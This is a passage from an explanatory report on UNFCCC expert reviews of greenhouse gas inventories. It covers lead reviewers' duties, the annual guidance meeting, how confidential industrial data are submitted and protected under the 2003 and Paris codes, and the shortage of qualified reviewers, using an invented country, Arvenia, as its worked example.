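The lead reviewers also coordinate the questions that go to the Party, working with a secretariat official called a technical review officer. Without this coordination, the energy and industry experts might separately ask the same national official how the inventory treats coal used in steelmaking. During the review week, the lead reviewers monitor progress, advise the others on technical points and make sure the team prioritizes problems from earlier reviews. They usually also review a sector or another part of the report themselves.

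After the review week, lead reviewers make sure that the report includes the Party's answers and that the findings follow the rules. Under the Paris rules, they guide the secretariat as it compiles and edits the final text. The rules also make them responsible for "consistency across Parties", so they have to look beyond their own team.

Lead reviewers have limited authority. The whole team is responsible for the report, and none of the provisions on lead reviewers gives them a casting vote or lets them overrule a sector expert. They rely mostly on persuasion and on knowing the rules better than their colleagues. They also may not extend the review to matters the rules exclude, such as whether a pledge is ambitious enough.

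The Kyoto system required lead reviewers to have extensive experience of preparing inventories or managing the national arrangements for them. They also had to have taken part in at least two reviews, including one visit, and completed a course on communication and on helping a team reach consensus. They served terms of two or three years, staggered so that they would not all leave together, and remained based at home between meetings and reviews. The Paris rules call only for "every effort" to choose people who have taken part in earlier reviews, and set no fixed term. This makes the role easier to fill, but gives a Party less assurance that its lead reviewer has taken part in a review before.

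### When reviewers disagree

A team issues a single report, so its members must agree on the text or at least accept it. If the energy expert finds a gap in Arvenia's coal data, the report presents it as the finding of all six members, including the waste expert. The decisions do not describe a vote or require the report to include dissenting opinions. If members disagree, the team can ask the Party for more evidence, word the finding more narrowly or drop it, and outside readers may never know there was a dispute.

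The provisions on teams contain no procedure for resolving a lasting disagreement within a team, and do not provide for calling in lead reviewers from other teams. Experienced reviewers can ask one another for advice, but the agreement they sign forbids them to disclose information acquired during a review, so they can safely discuss what a rule means but not a Party's unpublished figures.

The secretariat's "knowledge hubs" offer more formal help. According to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025), they collect difficult questions from teams and support the teams during reviews. Lead reviewers from other teams then consider the questions that need a common answer, but only at their annual meeting, when the team that raised a question may already have finished its report.

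The rules are more precise about disagreements between the team and the Party. In the older Annex I reviews, the Party could add its own explanation to the report. Under the Paris rules, the team must take the Party's comments into account but decides the final text itself.

The Kyoto Protocol needed a stronger procedure because a review team could replace a Party's estimate with its own. The team had 25 weeks from the filing deadline to list the problems it had found. The Party then had six weeks to answer or send a better estimate. If the problem remained, the team had eight weeks to calculate a replacement and explain its data, assumptions and method. The Party had four weeks to accept or reject the replacement, and it was treated as accepting if it didn't reply. The team finished its report in another four weeks, for a total of 47 weeks. If the Party rejected the replacement, the compliance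 committee received the Party's reasons and the team's recommendation, and made the decision.

### How the annual meeting builds common guidance

Lead reviewers have met regularly for more than twenty years. According to UNFCCC's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2004), the secretariat invited 32 experts to their second meeting, in Wellington in February 2004. It invited 105 to the May 2026 meeting in Bonn, and 87 took part, 27 of them remotely.

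When teams report difficulty with a disputed point, the secretariat records it and prepares a background paper. Working groups of lead reviewers and other experts discuss the paper before lead reviewers try to agree on an answer at the full meeting. The secretariat adds agreed answers to the review guidance, which later teams use. For example, the February 2026 version drew on the seven points that lead reviewers settled in September 2025.

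In May 2026, the meeting agreed on eight more points:

- Developing countries that take extra time to reply, or choose a centralized review instead of a visit, need not explain what capacity they lack. The report simply notes the choice.
- When a required table is missing, the team recommends that the Party supply it, even if the text contains the same information.
- If a climate target depends on outside help or other conditions, the Party itself states whether those conditions have been met.
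- European Union member states should cover both their own institutions and the Union's, and their projections for the joint target should be for the whole Union.
- Teams should not use projected emissions to judge progress, except where a Party has chosen a projection as its baseline.
- Parties may base projections on data older than their latest inventory.
- When a donor has not reported the grant-equivalent value of its finance, which for a loan is the part that amounts to a gift, the team can at most encourage it to do so.
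- Teams should distinguish between a fault in a report and the lack of staff, data or money that caused it.

The lead reviewers left open how to consider progress on a pledge using the indicators a Party has chosen, and what to do when one report covers several pledges.

They also gave only a provisional answer about recalculated inventories, which can change a Party's target. If a Party has promised to emit 40 per cent less than in 1990 and revises its 1990 figure from 100 to 110 million tonnes, its target rises from 60 to 66 million. For now, teams should ask the Party to explain any difference between the methods behind its pledge and those in its latest inventory, while the secretariat gathers more cases.

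The guidance on conditional targets shows how an agreed answer can keep review teams from treating similar countries differently. Two countries might each pledge to cut emissions by 20 per cent on their own, or by 35 per cent if richer countries pay for a new electricity grid. Both have cut emissions by 12 per cent and report that only half the money has arrived. Without an agreed answer, one team might use the larger target and find its country about a third of the way there, while another might use the smaller target and find its country 60 per cent of the way. Readers would think one government was doing much better than the other.

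Under the new guidance, both teams should consider progress towards the 20 per cent target and state that the 35 per cent target still depends on the conditions. If a country declared the conditions fully met, its team would assess the larger target in the usual way. A country can also ask for that assessment before the conditions are met. If its conditions are unclear, the team asks it to explain them and recommends a clearer explanation in the next report.

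This makes the procedure the same for everyone, but the results can still differ because the team is not allowed to judge for itself whether the conditions were met. If one of the two governments declared half the money sufficient and the other did not, their reports would again differ, this time because of their declarations.

One of the points settled in 2025 sets a similar rule for inventories in which a Party uses the simplest calculation method, based on default values, for one of its largest sources of emissions. If the Party's inventory document explains that it lacked the resources for a better method, the team only encourages it to improve. If the Party gives this explanation only during the review, the team also recommends adding it to the document. If the Party gives no explanation, the team recommends that it either use an appropriate method or document its reasons. Two Parties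 with equally rough figures can therefore receive different findings because of what they documented, but not because of which team reviewed them.

Guidance of this kind cannot change the treaty rules, and the handbook for inventory reviews is, by its own description, non-binding supporting material. Some Parties are also reviewed before the guidance is issued, and may receive findings that a later team would word differently.

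The meeting can also adjust the secretariat's own checks, and in May 2026 it asked for changes to the simplified review of Annex I inventories. In 2027, the test for odd jumps between years will cover only the latest five years of an inventory. This should reduce trivial findings, but the test will no longer detect odd jumps in earlier years. The secretariat will also publish the ranges it uses to test emission factors, so that Parties can see why it flagged a figure.

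### How consistent the teams are

UN Climate Change's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026) acknowledges that teams have developed "differing review practices" when they consider progress towards pledges, because countries set and measure their pledges in so many ways. In their May 2026 conclusions, the lead reviewers reported inconsistencies in how teams identified and ranked countries' needs for training and other help. Both accounts come from people who run or direct the reviews and have little reason to exaggerate the problem, but neither measures how large it is.

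The secretariat has studied the matter more systematically for the older reports. In 2020, it gave lead reviewers two papers on findings from reviews of developed countries' biennial reports, one on how teams had assessed completeness and transparency and the other on information about the effects of climate policies. The lead reviewers found the analyses useful and asked the secretariat to continue them with the next round of reports.

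Comparing published reports is a weak test of whether review teams are equally strict, because the rules assign each submission to a single team. If one country receives ten recommendations and another receives thirty, the second team may have been stricter, or the second inventory may have been worse. A better test would be to give several teams the same mock report, such as one the secretariat has used in training, and compare their findings.

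*Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* points out that a review checks an inventory against agreed requirements, not against independent measurements. Two careful teams could apply every rule identically and both accept the same false fuel statistics, so even perfect agreement between teams would not show that the emissions figures were right.

### What the compliance committee needs from lead reviewers

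Consistency has become more important because the Paris compliance committee may use the teams' findings. The committee still has to decide what counts as "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules. Its two co-chairs observed the lead reviewers' meeting in September 2025 and joined a panel discussion with two experienced lead reviewers in May 2026. Under the earlier Kyoto system, 14 members of the Bureau of the Compliance Committee also attended the 2019 meeting of inventory lead reviewers, according to UNFCCC's *Conclusions and recommendations* (2019).

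Lead reviewers are to share their experience of reviews so that the committee can develop criteria from the recommendations in published reports. They do not propose cases or decide whether a Party has broken the rules. Recommendations can concern anything from a missing table to an industry left out of the inventory, and the lead reviewers' experience helps the committee identify the serious ones.

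The committee could look at how much of a country's emissions a problem affects and whether successive teams have reported it. The number of recommendations would be a poor criterion, since one team may write a single recommendation about a country's forestry data where another writes three. Lead reviewers have to follow up earlier findings, which should help to establish how long a problem has lasted. But most Parties have had at most one review under the Paris rules, so the committee will have little evidence of how long problems last until teams have reviewed the second BTRs.

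## How confidential inventory data are submitted, read and protected

Review teams sometimes need figures that a Party keeps out of its published tables, usually because the figures would reveal a single company's business. Governments adopted a code of practice for such data in 2003, and the secretariat has since written another for reviews under the Paris Agreement. Under both codes, the Party decides what is confidential and whether to show it to reviewers. The Kyoto Protocol was stricter, because a Party that withheld data could end up with a higher emissions figure.

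### How a national total can reveal one factory's output

Suppose that Arvenia, the invented country in the earlier example, has a single nitric acid plant. Making nitric acid releases nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. The plant makes 200,000 tonnes of acid a year and releases 7 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne, so the inventory entry is 1,400 tonnes of nitrous oxide. Anyone who knows the usual emission factor can divide 1,400 tonnes by 7 kilograms to get the plant's output. If a trade directory gives the plant's capacity as 250,000 tonnes, customers can also work out that a fifth of it is unused, which helps them bargain for a lower price.

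A second firm making the acid would not do much to keep production figures confidential. If the inventory gave the two firms' combined output, each could subtract its own to find the other's. With three firms, each could find only the combined output of the other two.

Arvenia can enter "C" for confidential instead of a number, but the tables also contain totals. Suppose Arvenia has two other chemical plants that release nitrous oxide, one making adipic acid and one making caprolactam, both raw materials for nylon.

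| Source of nitrous oxide | True figure (tonnes) | Published, hiding one source | Published, hiding all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitric acid | 1,400 | C | C |
| Adipic acid | 650 | 650 | C |
| Caprolactam | 450 | 450 | C |
| Total | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

If Arvenia hides only nitric acid, a reader can subtract the other two figures, 650 and 450, from the total of 2,500 and recover the 1,400. If it hides all three, the reader knows only that the nitric acid plant released between nothing and 2,500 tonnes, which is consistent with any output up to full capacity. The three sources also have to emit the same gas. Parties report each gas separately, so combining the plant with a source of carbon dioxide would leave the plant's nitrous oxide figure visible.

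Under the Paris rules, Parties are to report the most detailed figures possible but may aggregate some of them to protect "confidential business and military information". UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling*, an early draft of the Paris code, lists where the reporting tables allow this. For leaks from oil and gas systems, for example, a Party may merge several rows into one if it explains why in a box beside the table.

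Aggregation makes errors harder to find. If Arvenia's statisticians used a factor of 3.5 kilograms by mistake, the nitric acid entry would fall to 700 tonnes and the total to 1,800. A reviewer who saw the plant's output and emissions would notice the low factor, but one who saw only the total would have no more reason to question 1,800 tonnes than 2,500. The missing 700 tonnes have the same warming effect as about 186,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

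When a Party reports "C" (confidential) instead of a figure, the UNFCCC handbook for inventory reviewers suggests checking whether the secrecy is necessary, whether the Party has given a legal basis for it, and whether the totals include the hidden emissions. The easiest way to check the last point is to subtract the published rows from the total, but a competitor could recover the figure the same way. If the Party has hidden the figure well enough to prevent this, reviewers need to see the confidential data.

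### Why governments wrote rules for showing secrets

Article 12 of the Convention lets a Party designate information as confidential, and the secretariat must then combine it with other data before any review body sees it. In 2001, the annual conference of the Parties invited governments to comment, by August 2002, on how Kyoto reviewers should handle such information. UNFCCC's *Views on the treatment of confidential data during the review activities* (2002) reproduces the only two replies from governments, one from the United States and a joint one from New Zealand and Canada.

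The United States pointed out that if Parties always used this right, reviewers would never receive confidential data and would need no rules for handling it. But a Party might choose to show more than it had to, and the United States wanted rules that would not discourage this. New Zealand and Canada were more concerned about the readers of review reports, arguing that other governments should be able to assess the data behind a team's conclusions. They asked the secretariat to look for ways to publish as much as possible.

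In both replies, the governments wanted as few people as possible to see the data. The United States wanted no confidential data sent to desk reviewers under any circumstances, because the secretariat could not check how they handled it. New Zealand and Canada would have allowed desk reviewers to receive it if Parties could agree on safeguards.

The United States also proposed that any claim of confidentiality should count as valid if the Party gave a reason, at least until governments agreed on criteria. The Convention had called for such criteria, but the secretariat proposed none when it drafted the code, and the adopted code still describes them as "to be established".

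At the time, few Parties claimed confidentiality. UNFCCC's *Treatment of confidential data in the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003) counted 13 Annex I Parties that had claimed it, or had aggregated data to hide individual figures, in their inventories of 2000 to 2002. Most claims concerned industrial processes. Six Parties had claims in the chemical industry, six in metals and five in the use of fluorinated gases, for example in making semiconductors. Only a few claims concerned energy, including one on the reference approach, the cross-check on emissions from fuel. The secretariat's table shows no claims in agriculture, forestry or waste.

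The secretariat expected the amount of confidential data to stay small, but thought new rules might encourage Parties to submit more. Its count does not show how much of each country's emissions the claims covered, or how common such claims are in developing countries, which now report under the Paris rules. Smaller economies probably have more products that only one factory makes.

### The route through Bonn under the 2003 code

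Suppose Arvenia wanted to show its nitric acid output to the six-member team from the earlier example, but in a centralized review under the older rules. UNFCCC's *Code of Practice for the Treatment of Confidential Information* (2003) sets out how it would submit the figure. The government's focal point first sends a signed notice that the figure is confidential. The notice must include the basis for the claim, such as a statistics law that forbids publishing data about a single firm. The secretariat confirms receipt and promises in writing to protect the data. Arvenia submits the figure on paper, separately from the rest of the inventory.

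The secretariat had considered electronic transfer. It thought that encryption was feasible, but that developing it was not the best use of money for so little data.

Under the UNFCCC procedures for implementing the code, staff put the document in a locked filing cabinet used only for confidential information, and do not enter the figure in the emissions database. Staff log when the document arrived, which Party sent it, and each time someone takes it out or returns it. Access is limited to staff who need it, such as the official coordinating Arvenia's review. If the team is meeting in another building, the official carries the document there in a sealed envelope and stays with it.

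The same "need to know" rule applies to the experts. Normally, only the lead reviewers and the reviewer of the sector concerned may read the document. In Arvenia's team, these would be the two lead reviewers (the Brazilian generalist and the Canadian energy expert) and the Japanese industry expert. They may read it only while the responsible official is present, and may not copy it. Any notes that contain the figure are also confidential. The experts' access ends when the review week does.

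The other three experts do not see the figure, although the whole team is responsible for the report. They have to trust their colleagues that the nitric acid estimate is sound. This seems reasonable for a waste expert, who would probably add little to the discussion, but fewer people can then notice a mistake or a biased judgement.

These precautions protect a long file better than a single number, because an expert who has read "200,000 tonnes" can remember it without copying anything. The main protection for Arvenia's plant is therefore that few people read the figure and that they are reluctant to break a promise.

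The report may not contain confidential information, so a team that found the mistaken factor could publish either the correct factor or the resulting error in emissions, but not both. If the report said that the factor should be 7 kilograms instead of 3.5 and that the correction adds 700 tonnes of nitrous oxide, a reader could divide 700 tonnes by the difference of 3.5 kilograms to get the plant's output.

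The secretariat had also proposed that a report should mention when a team had considered confidential data, along with any relevant conclusions. The adopted code does not require this, so readers may not know whether the team saw the underlying data before accepting an estimate. UNFCCC's newer *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* partly addresses this problem for reviews under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which covers trade in emission reductions between countries. Teams that find discrepancies in confidential data must document them in the report without revealing the data. The Paris code for inventories has no equivalent rule.

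Under the 2003 procedures, experts in a desk review received no confidential data. The UNFCCC note argued that this would do little harm, since desk reviews took place only in the two years after a visit. But experts in the other review formats also had to finish their findings without the data once they went home. In a 2003 UNFCCC decision, governments asked for ways to give reviewers access when they were neither in the country under review nor at the secretariat's office.

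### When the host keeps the data

A Party that does not want to send confidential data to the secretariat in Bonn can show it to the review team during a visit. Under the 2003 code, the experts then read the data under the Party's supervision and follow the Party's procedures. They have the same duty of confidentiality as in a centralized review. By 2003, some countries had already let visiting teams see confidential information.

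This means Arvenia's production figure never leaves the country. An official could show the industry expert the plant's annual return in a room at the statistics office, then put it back in the safe. The expert could also question the person who compiled the estimate, which is harder in a centralized review.

But Arvenia would also decide which documents she sees, since access is at the Party's discretion. The UNFCCC procedures advise teams to settle every question about confidential data during the visit, because they cannot see the data afterwards. If a question came up while she was drafting her findings at home, she would have to rely on her memory or on Arvenia's answer. The secretariat would have no copy for the next team to compare with later figures.

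The Paris code keeps this option and encourages the secretariat to use it as much as possible, so that less confidential material enters UNFCCC systems. To fill the resulting gap in the record, the code allows the team to write a summary of its discussion with the Party, without the confidential figures, and the secretariat to archive it.

### What changed in the Paris code

UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (14 August 2025) adapts the 2003 rules to electronic files and to the wider content of a biennial transparency report. The table compares it with the 2003 code and that code's implementing procedures.

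| Subject | 2003 code and procedures | Paris code of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Annex I inventories | Any part of the report, including progress towards the pledge and support |
| Legal basis for the claim | Party "shall" give it | Party "should" give it |
| Transfer | Paper only | Encrypted electronic system, with as little paper as possible |
| Record | Log of documents received, taken out and returned | Confidential Assets Register, listing year, Party, subject and category of information |
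| Visit | Party may supervise reading | Same |
| Centralized review | Experts read under an official's supervision | Authorised experts use the electronic system |
| Desk review | No confidential data | Authorised experts use the electronic system |
| End of experts' access | End of the review week | End of the review process |
| Copying by experts | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Later release | No provision | Only with the Party's consent, even after 20 years |

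Under the secretariat's general practice, confidential information automatically becomes open after 20 years. The 20-year rule for data from Paris reviews is an exception, because someone has to ask for the information and the secretariat then seeks the Party's consent. Few production figures are still commercially sensitive after two decades, so the exception matters more for military information.

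The longer access period lets experts check confidential data after the review week. The team for the Bonn review of 4–8 May 2026 had four months or more to complete its report, but under the old procedures its experts would have lost access on 8 May. Under the new procedures, they could still check the data when the Party commented on the draft. The disadvantage is that confidential files stay open to them for several more months.

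Including desk reviews is a bigger change, because an expert may now open Arvenia's figure in an office thousands of kilometres away, with no official in the room. Encryption protects the file from outsiders but does not stop an authorised reader from photographing the screen. The American objection of 2002 still applies because the secretariat cannot watch what the expert does.

The secretariat's online review tool makes confidential files harder to protect. The confidentiality code forbids experts to copy these files or save them elsewhere, but the tool lets users with the right permissions download and share documents, according to its March 2026 manual, included in the UNFCCC handbook. They can also export questions and answers to a spreadsheet "for offline review and sharing". These functions are useful for ordinary review work, and the secretariat can limit each user's permissions.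 But the manual describes no separate procedure for confidential files, so their protection depends heavily on how staff set those permissions.

The new code also covers consultants who help the secretariat with reviews. They sign their own agreement and must confirm every year that they have no conflict of interest with the Parties whose reviews they support. Secretariat managers may see confidential data if the team needs help deciding whether to make a recommendation. Somewhat more people may therefore see the data than under the 2003 procedures, though each must still have a need to know.

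Governments adopted the 2003 code themselves. The Paris code is a secretariat document that may be revised "as necessary", with Parties notified of any update. This makes the Paris code easier to update for new software, but a Party has less assurance that the rules under which it submitted confidential data will stay the same.

### What each expert signs

Before starting work on a Paris review, each expert must sign an agreement attached to the code. The expert ticks a box to declare whether they have a potential conflict of interest with any Party under review, explains any conflict, and initials promises to keep the information secret and use it only for the review.

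An expert who declares a conflict goes to another team. If the conflict emerges after the review has started, the secretariat tries to move the expert to another team or another Party. If it can't, the expert may stay, but may not see that Party's confidential information and must leave any discussion of it. This keeps the review going when a replacement would be hard to find.

The code defines a conflict of interest as a personal interest that interferes with an expert's duties or impartiality, and gives the example of someone who helped prepare the report under review. The owner of Arvenia's nitric acid plant would worry more about a reviewer who advises a rival chemical company. The definition seems broad enough to include that reviewer, but the form covers only conflicts "related to the Party/Parties", so an expert might honestly overlook a business connection with a foreign competitor.

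The secretariat depends on experts to declare such connections. Under the 2003 procedures, a manager had to verify that an expert had no disclosed conflict before authorising access, but this check did not cover undisclosed conflicts. Neither code requires staff to look into an expert's employers, clients or investments.

Experts' duty of secrecy continues indefinitely after the review. It covers more than the data a Party has marked confidential. Experts may not disclose any unpublished information from a review unless both the Party and the secretariat agree, and they may not discuss the Party's information with the media or the public.

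The agreement also lets the secretariat, "under exceptional circumstances", bring in lead reviewers from other teams when the members of a team cannot agree. The treaty rules on teams have no such procedure. The outside reviewers may not see confidential data, so in a dispute about Arvenia's nitric acid, they could explain how to apply the guidelines but could not judge whether the plant's figures were plausible.

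Breaking the agreement has firmer consequences than it used to. Under UNFCCC's *Agreement for Expert Review Services*, which accompanied the 2003 code, a breach "may" lead to the expert's removal from the review. Under the version used for reviews under the Paris Agreement, a breach "will" lead to removal and a ban from future reviews of biennial transparency reports.

Experts can also face legal action. UNFCCC's *Agreement for expert review services* (2004), in the version the secretariat presented to governments that May, warned that third parties might bring claims over leaked data and the expert might be personally liable. The Paris code still requires the secretariat to make experts aware of their personal liability. Experts have no immunity from legal action unless the reviewed Party specifically agrees to it, but the secretariat keeps its immunity. If an expert leaked Arvenia's figure,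 the plant's owner could try to sue the expert but would find it much harder to sue the secretariat.

The lack of immunity should make experts more careful with secrets, but it also leaves them more exposed to the government they are reviewing. A government that disliked a finding could accuse a visiting expert of mishandling data, and the expert would have to answer in that country's courts. Only the reviewed Party can agree to immunity, and a government likely to make such an accusation may be the least willing to grant it.

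### How much protection the rules give

Under the Paris code, only Parties can designate information as confidential. Reviewers can ask why a figure is secret, but nothing in the code lets them or the secretariat reject the claim. The code says a Party "should" give a legal basis, but the reviewers and the secretariat have to keep the information secret even if it doesn't. A government can therefore use confidentiality to protect a company or to hide a weak estimate, and a reviewer often can't tell which.

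This rule makes sense if the aim is to persuade Parties to share data. Arvenia would be less willing to send its production figure to Bonn if a panel of foreigners could later declare it public. But the rule also applies to data that a Party never intends to share, and there it gives the Party a reason to refuse and no incentive to cooperate.

The penalties for experts are light compared with the value of some secrets. A ban would do little to deter someone who already planned to stop reviewing, or whose government asked for the information and will look after them. The agreement sets no fines and no procedure for investigating suspected leaks. Any damages would depend on national law, and a company would have to prove who leaked a number that its staff, its customers and the statistics office also knew.

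In 2003, the secretariat suggested reporting an expert's misconduct to the government that had nominated them. The agreements that followed do not provide for this, though they do allow that government to be sent, on request, a copy of the expert's letter of recognition for good service. A government that learned of a breach might at least stop nominating the expert for other work.

The UNFCCC's codes, agreements and 2003 account of its experience mention no leak by a reviewer and no refusal of access by a Party. This is weak evidence that the system works, because the 2003 account was written before the code took effect, the codes do not require the secretariat to publish breaches, and a careful leak might go unnoticed. Refusals should be easier to find in the reports of Kyoto reviews, where teams had to list them.

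The protection may well be good enough for ordinary industrial data. Few people see the figures, which are often a year or two old, and an expert who leaked them would risk their reputation in a small field. A competitor could probably learn about a plant more easily from a former employee. The protection seems weaker for information that another government badly wants, because governments nominate most of the experts.

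### What happened when a Kyoto Party withheld data

The Kyoto Protocol gave Parties a stronger reason to show their data. Under the UNFCCC rules that governments adopted for the Protocol in 2005, a review team could ask a Party for the data behind an estimate. The Party could designate the data as confidential, and should then explain the basis for protecting them. Once assured that they would be kept confidential, the Party "shall submit" the data in accordance with its own law and in a way that let the team assess the estimate.

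If the team still did not get access, its report had to list the confidential information it had requested but not seen. Other governments could then tell which estimates lacked support without seeing the data.

If a Party's information was not transparent enough, then under the technical guidance the team should also begin the procedure for an adjustment, which replaced the Party's estimate with a deliberately conservative one. This applied even if the team could not tell whether the original estimate was too high or too low. Suppose Arvenia had reported 1,400 tonnes of nitrous oxide but refused to show the plant's output, and the team's replacement estimate was 1,750 tonnes. In Kyoto's first period, from 2008 to 2012, a tonne of nitrous oxide counted as 310 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For the additional 350 tonnes, Arvenia would have needed emission units covering another 108,500 tonnes of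 carbon dioxide equivalent, even if its own figure had been correct.

Arvenia could not have gained from this procedure, because the team could not apply an adjustment that lowered a Party's emissions for those years. Arvenia could only lose units by keeping the figure secret, and it would have had to decide whether the plant's privacy was worth the possible loss.

Teams normally could not adjust years before the one under review, but governments made an exception for confidential data. Suppose Arvenia had used the mistaken factor of 3.5 kilograms from 2008 onward, making each year's inventory 700 tonnes too low, equivalent to 217,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If reviewers did not get access to the 2008 and 2009 data until a team reviewed the 2010 inventory, that team could recommend adjustments for all three years, a total of 651,000 tonnes before any conservative margin. Without the exception,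 Arvenia would have kept the benefit of underreporting in the first two years. The lists in earlier reports showed which years a later team could reopen.

This was especially useful after desk reviews, because experts in those reviews received no confidential data, even if the Party was willing to share them. For the last year of each Kyoto period, governments also required every Annex I Party to have a visit or a centralized review, so teams had at least one chance to ask for the data before the final accounts.

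Governments softened the penalty by deciding that, when a team reopened earlier years, only the current year's adjustment would count towards the test of whether a country could trade emission units. Arvenia would have had to cover its past emissions, but it could not have lost the right to trade because of the corrections for 2008 and 2009.

Paris teams cannot replace an estimate, so a Party that withholds data runs no comparable risk. But when a Party aggregates figures for confidentiality, the Paris rules require it to tell the team which methods, assumptions and sources of information it used. If Arvenia did not do this, the team could recommend that it do so. A proper explanation would probably reveal the mistaken factor of 3.5 kilograms. But Arvenia could meet the requirement by explaining its method and still withhold the plant's output, and the team would then have no way to check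 whether the plant had made 200,000 tonnes of acid.

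## Why qualified reviewers are too few and unevenly spread

The rules on training, team balance and confidentiality are of little use if the secretariat cannot find enough experts. According to Hanle and colleagues, the secretariat told governments every year from at least 2006 that the experts they nominated were too few, too poorly funded or from too few countries. The Paris training programme has since produced many more certified reviewers, but experts still decline 28 per cent of the secretariat's invitations, the same share as in 2011.

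### Four ways to count reviewers

The number of experts on the roster is the least useful measure of how many reviewers are available. Fewer have passed the examinations, fewer still accept when the secretariat invites them, and some who accept never finish their part of the report.

The table gives the counts for four periods. The 2008 and 2011 figures come from the 2008 and 2011 editions of UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories*. The 2017 figures come from Hanle and colleagues, and those in the last row from UNFCCC's *Webinar on the progress of ETF implementation under the Paris Agreement* (2026). The first three rows cover only reviewers of Annex I inventories, while the last covers reviewers of every part of a biennial transparency report (BTR).

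| Period | On the roster | Qualified | Invited | Declined | Served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 481 | about 140 | – | – | 119 |
| 2011 | 770 | 288 | 224 | 62 (28%) | 126 |
| 2017 | 1,147 | 519 | 151 | 42 (28%) | – |
| 2024–25 | – | 707, later 1,307 | – | 28% | 295 |

Between 2008 and 2011, the roster grew by nearly 300 names and the number of qualified reviewers doubled, but the number who served on reviews rose by only seven, even though more were needed. In 2011, the secretariat cancelled one of its eight planned centralized reviews for lack of reviewers, and only one of the other seven had a complete team. For one of these reviews, it invited 24 people to fill a team of 13. Seven declined, seven could come only on other dates, and ten took part.

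The roster overstates the supply partly because few governments keep it up to date. In 2008, many of the people on it had changed jobs, and others had never taken the training or had failed the examination. The secretariat described a "severe shortage of available experts" in UNFCCC's *Draft training programme for review experts* (2014).

Late reports are the best indication of how many reviewers finish their work. Of the 42 reports from the 2010 reviews, 19 came out more than a year after the inventories were due. UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2013) records only eight reports published within a year in the 2011 cycle, and 16 of 43 in the 2012 cycle. The secretariat mainly blamed the experts' other commitments, though some Parties also caused delays by sending their comments late or in several rounds. Hanle and colleagues write that many experts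 "disappear" after the review week and leave their share of the drafting to others.

### The backlog under the Paris Agreement

According to UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025), by 30 September 2025 Parties had submitted 110 reports, and the secretariat had completed 40 reviews and published 11 review reports. The secretariat had assembled 44 teams for 46 Parties, with 335 "expert participations", which counts someone who serves on two teams twice.

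In these figures, a review counts as "completed" once its review week is over, although the report may be months away. Of the 40 review weeks, 32 had ended by May 2025. The rules allow about four months from the end of a review week to the final report, or six if a developing country takes extra time to comment. Some of the 21 or more missing reports were therefore probably late, though the extra time may account for others.

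The queue has since shortened. Jean (2026) reported in *TER implementation and outlook* on 11 June 2026 that Parties had submitted 133 reports and the secretariat had held 82 reviews. That left 51 Parties waiting, compared with 70 the previous September. The secretariat had scheduled 30 more reviews for the rest of 2026 and seven for 2027.

It may soon lengthen again, because the second BTRs are due on 31 December 2026. The secretariat tentatively plans 80 reviews for 2027, 70 of them of second reports, compared with 47 in all of 2025. Even with those reviews, its plan covers only 122 of the 133 first reports.

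### How many reviewers the system needs

The September 2025 figures show 335 participations for 46 Parties, or 7.3 for each Party, so reviewing 110 reports would take roughly 800 participations. UN Climate Change's *Technical Reviews Advance Climate Transparency and Reporting Capacity* (2025) gives a similar ratio for the first half of that year, with 225 experts for 29 reviews. By the end of 2025, the secretariat had filled 379 places in 50 reviews, or 7.6 for each review. At that rate, the 133 reports submitted by June 2026 would need about 1,010 places.

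These estimates are probably somewhat high, because they assume that later reviews need as many experts as the early ones, most of which were visits with a separate team for each Party. Many of the Parties still waiting for review are small. Hanle and colleagues thought that an industrialised country might need nine experts but that five could be enough for a small economy with few significant sectors. Centralized reviews, in which one expert covers more than one Party, would also reduce the number needed.

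Some reviewers fill more than one place on review teams. In 2024 and 2025, 295 people filled the 379 places, about 1.3 places each, so at that rate 800 places would take about 620 people. The secretariat would also have to send about 1,110 invitations, because only 72 per cent are accepted. Hanle and colleagues allowed for refusals by adding 28 per cent to the number of experts needed. Their forecast was too low on this point, because with a 28 per cent refusal rate it takes 139 invitations to fill 100 places. Even so, they concluded that if every Party reported, the first Paris reviews would need about three times as many experts as the reviews of 2017 and 2018.

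Of the 1,307 eligible experts, 864 (66 per cent) responded to the secretariat's survey about their availability for February to May 2026. A year earlier, when the pool was about half the size, 77 per cent responded. Training has therefore brought in more people who are willing to answer, but fewer than the growth in certificates suggests.

The pool also includes people who can review only one part of a report. An expert in climate finance cannot serve as the energy reviewer, and most newcomers have not passed the energy examination. Even a long roster may lack a suitable reviewer, because the secretariat often needs someone as specific as an energy expert from a developed country who reads Russian and is free in the second week of September.

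### Why experts decline or drop out

Reviewers are not paid for their time. The secretariat covers travel and a daily allowance for experts from developing countries, but experts from developed countries normally need their government or employer to pay these expenses. This excludes some of the best-qualified people. Hanle and colleagues knew of many experts from Annex I countries who had stopped reviewing only because they no longer worked for their governments and had nobody else to cover their costs.

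Some governments have long failed to pay for their experts to take part in reviews. In 2008, Greece did not support its experts' participation because of funding problems. In 2013, twelve experts nominated by Annex I Parties, most of them from former Eastern bloc countries, asked the UNFCCC secretariat for exceptional help with their costs. In its January 2026 webinar, the secretariat listed its inability to meet such requests among its current difficulties.

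Even when their travel is funded, reviewers need time away from their regular jobs. An employer may agree to a week in Bonn without realising that the expert will also need time to prepare beforehand and to help finish the report afterwards. Once the expert is back at work, their manager's requests usually take priority over the lead reviewer's. In their May 2026 conclusions, the UNFCCC lead reviewers asked governments to release experts from their normal duties at every stage of a review.

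Desk reviews make this conflict worse. They cost the secretariat the least, but experts receive no daily allowance and work from their own offices, where they still have their usual work to do. Many prefer to volunteer for a country visit, where they review only one country and can talk to the people who compiled its inventory.

Because so many people decline invitations, the same ones are invited again and again. Only 503 people took part in Annex I inventory reviews between 2000 and 2018, although each year's reviews needed about 150. Hanle and colleagues describe a tired core group, some of whom served on two or more reviews a year and had to cover for colleagues who stopped taking part. Hanle and colleagues also expected many of the people who had built the system to retire or change jobs.

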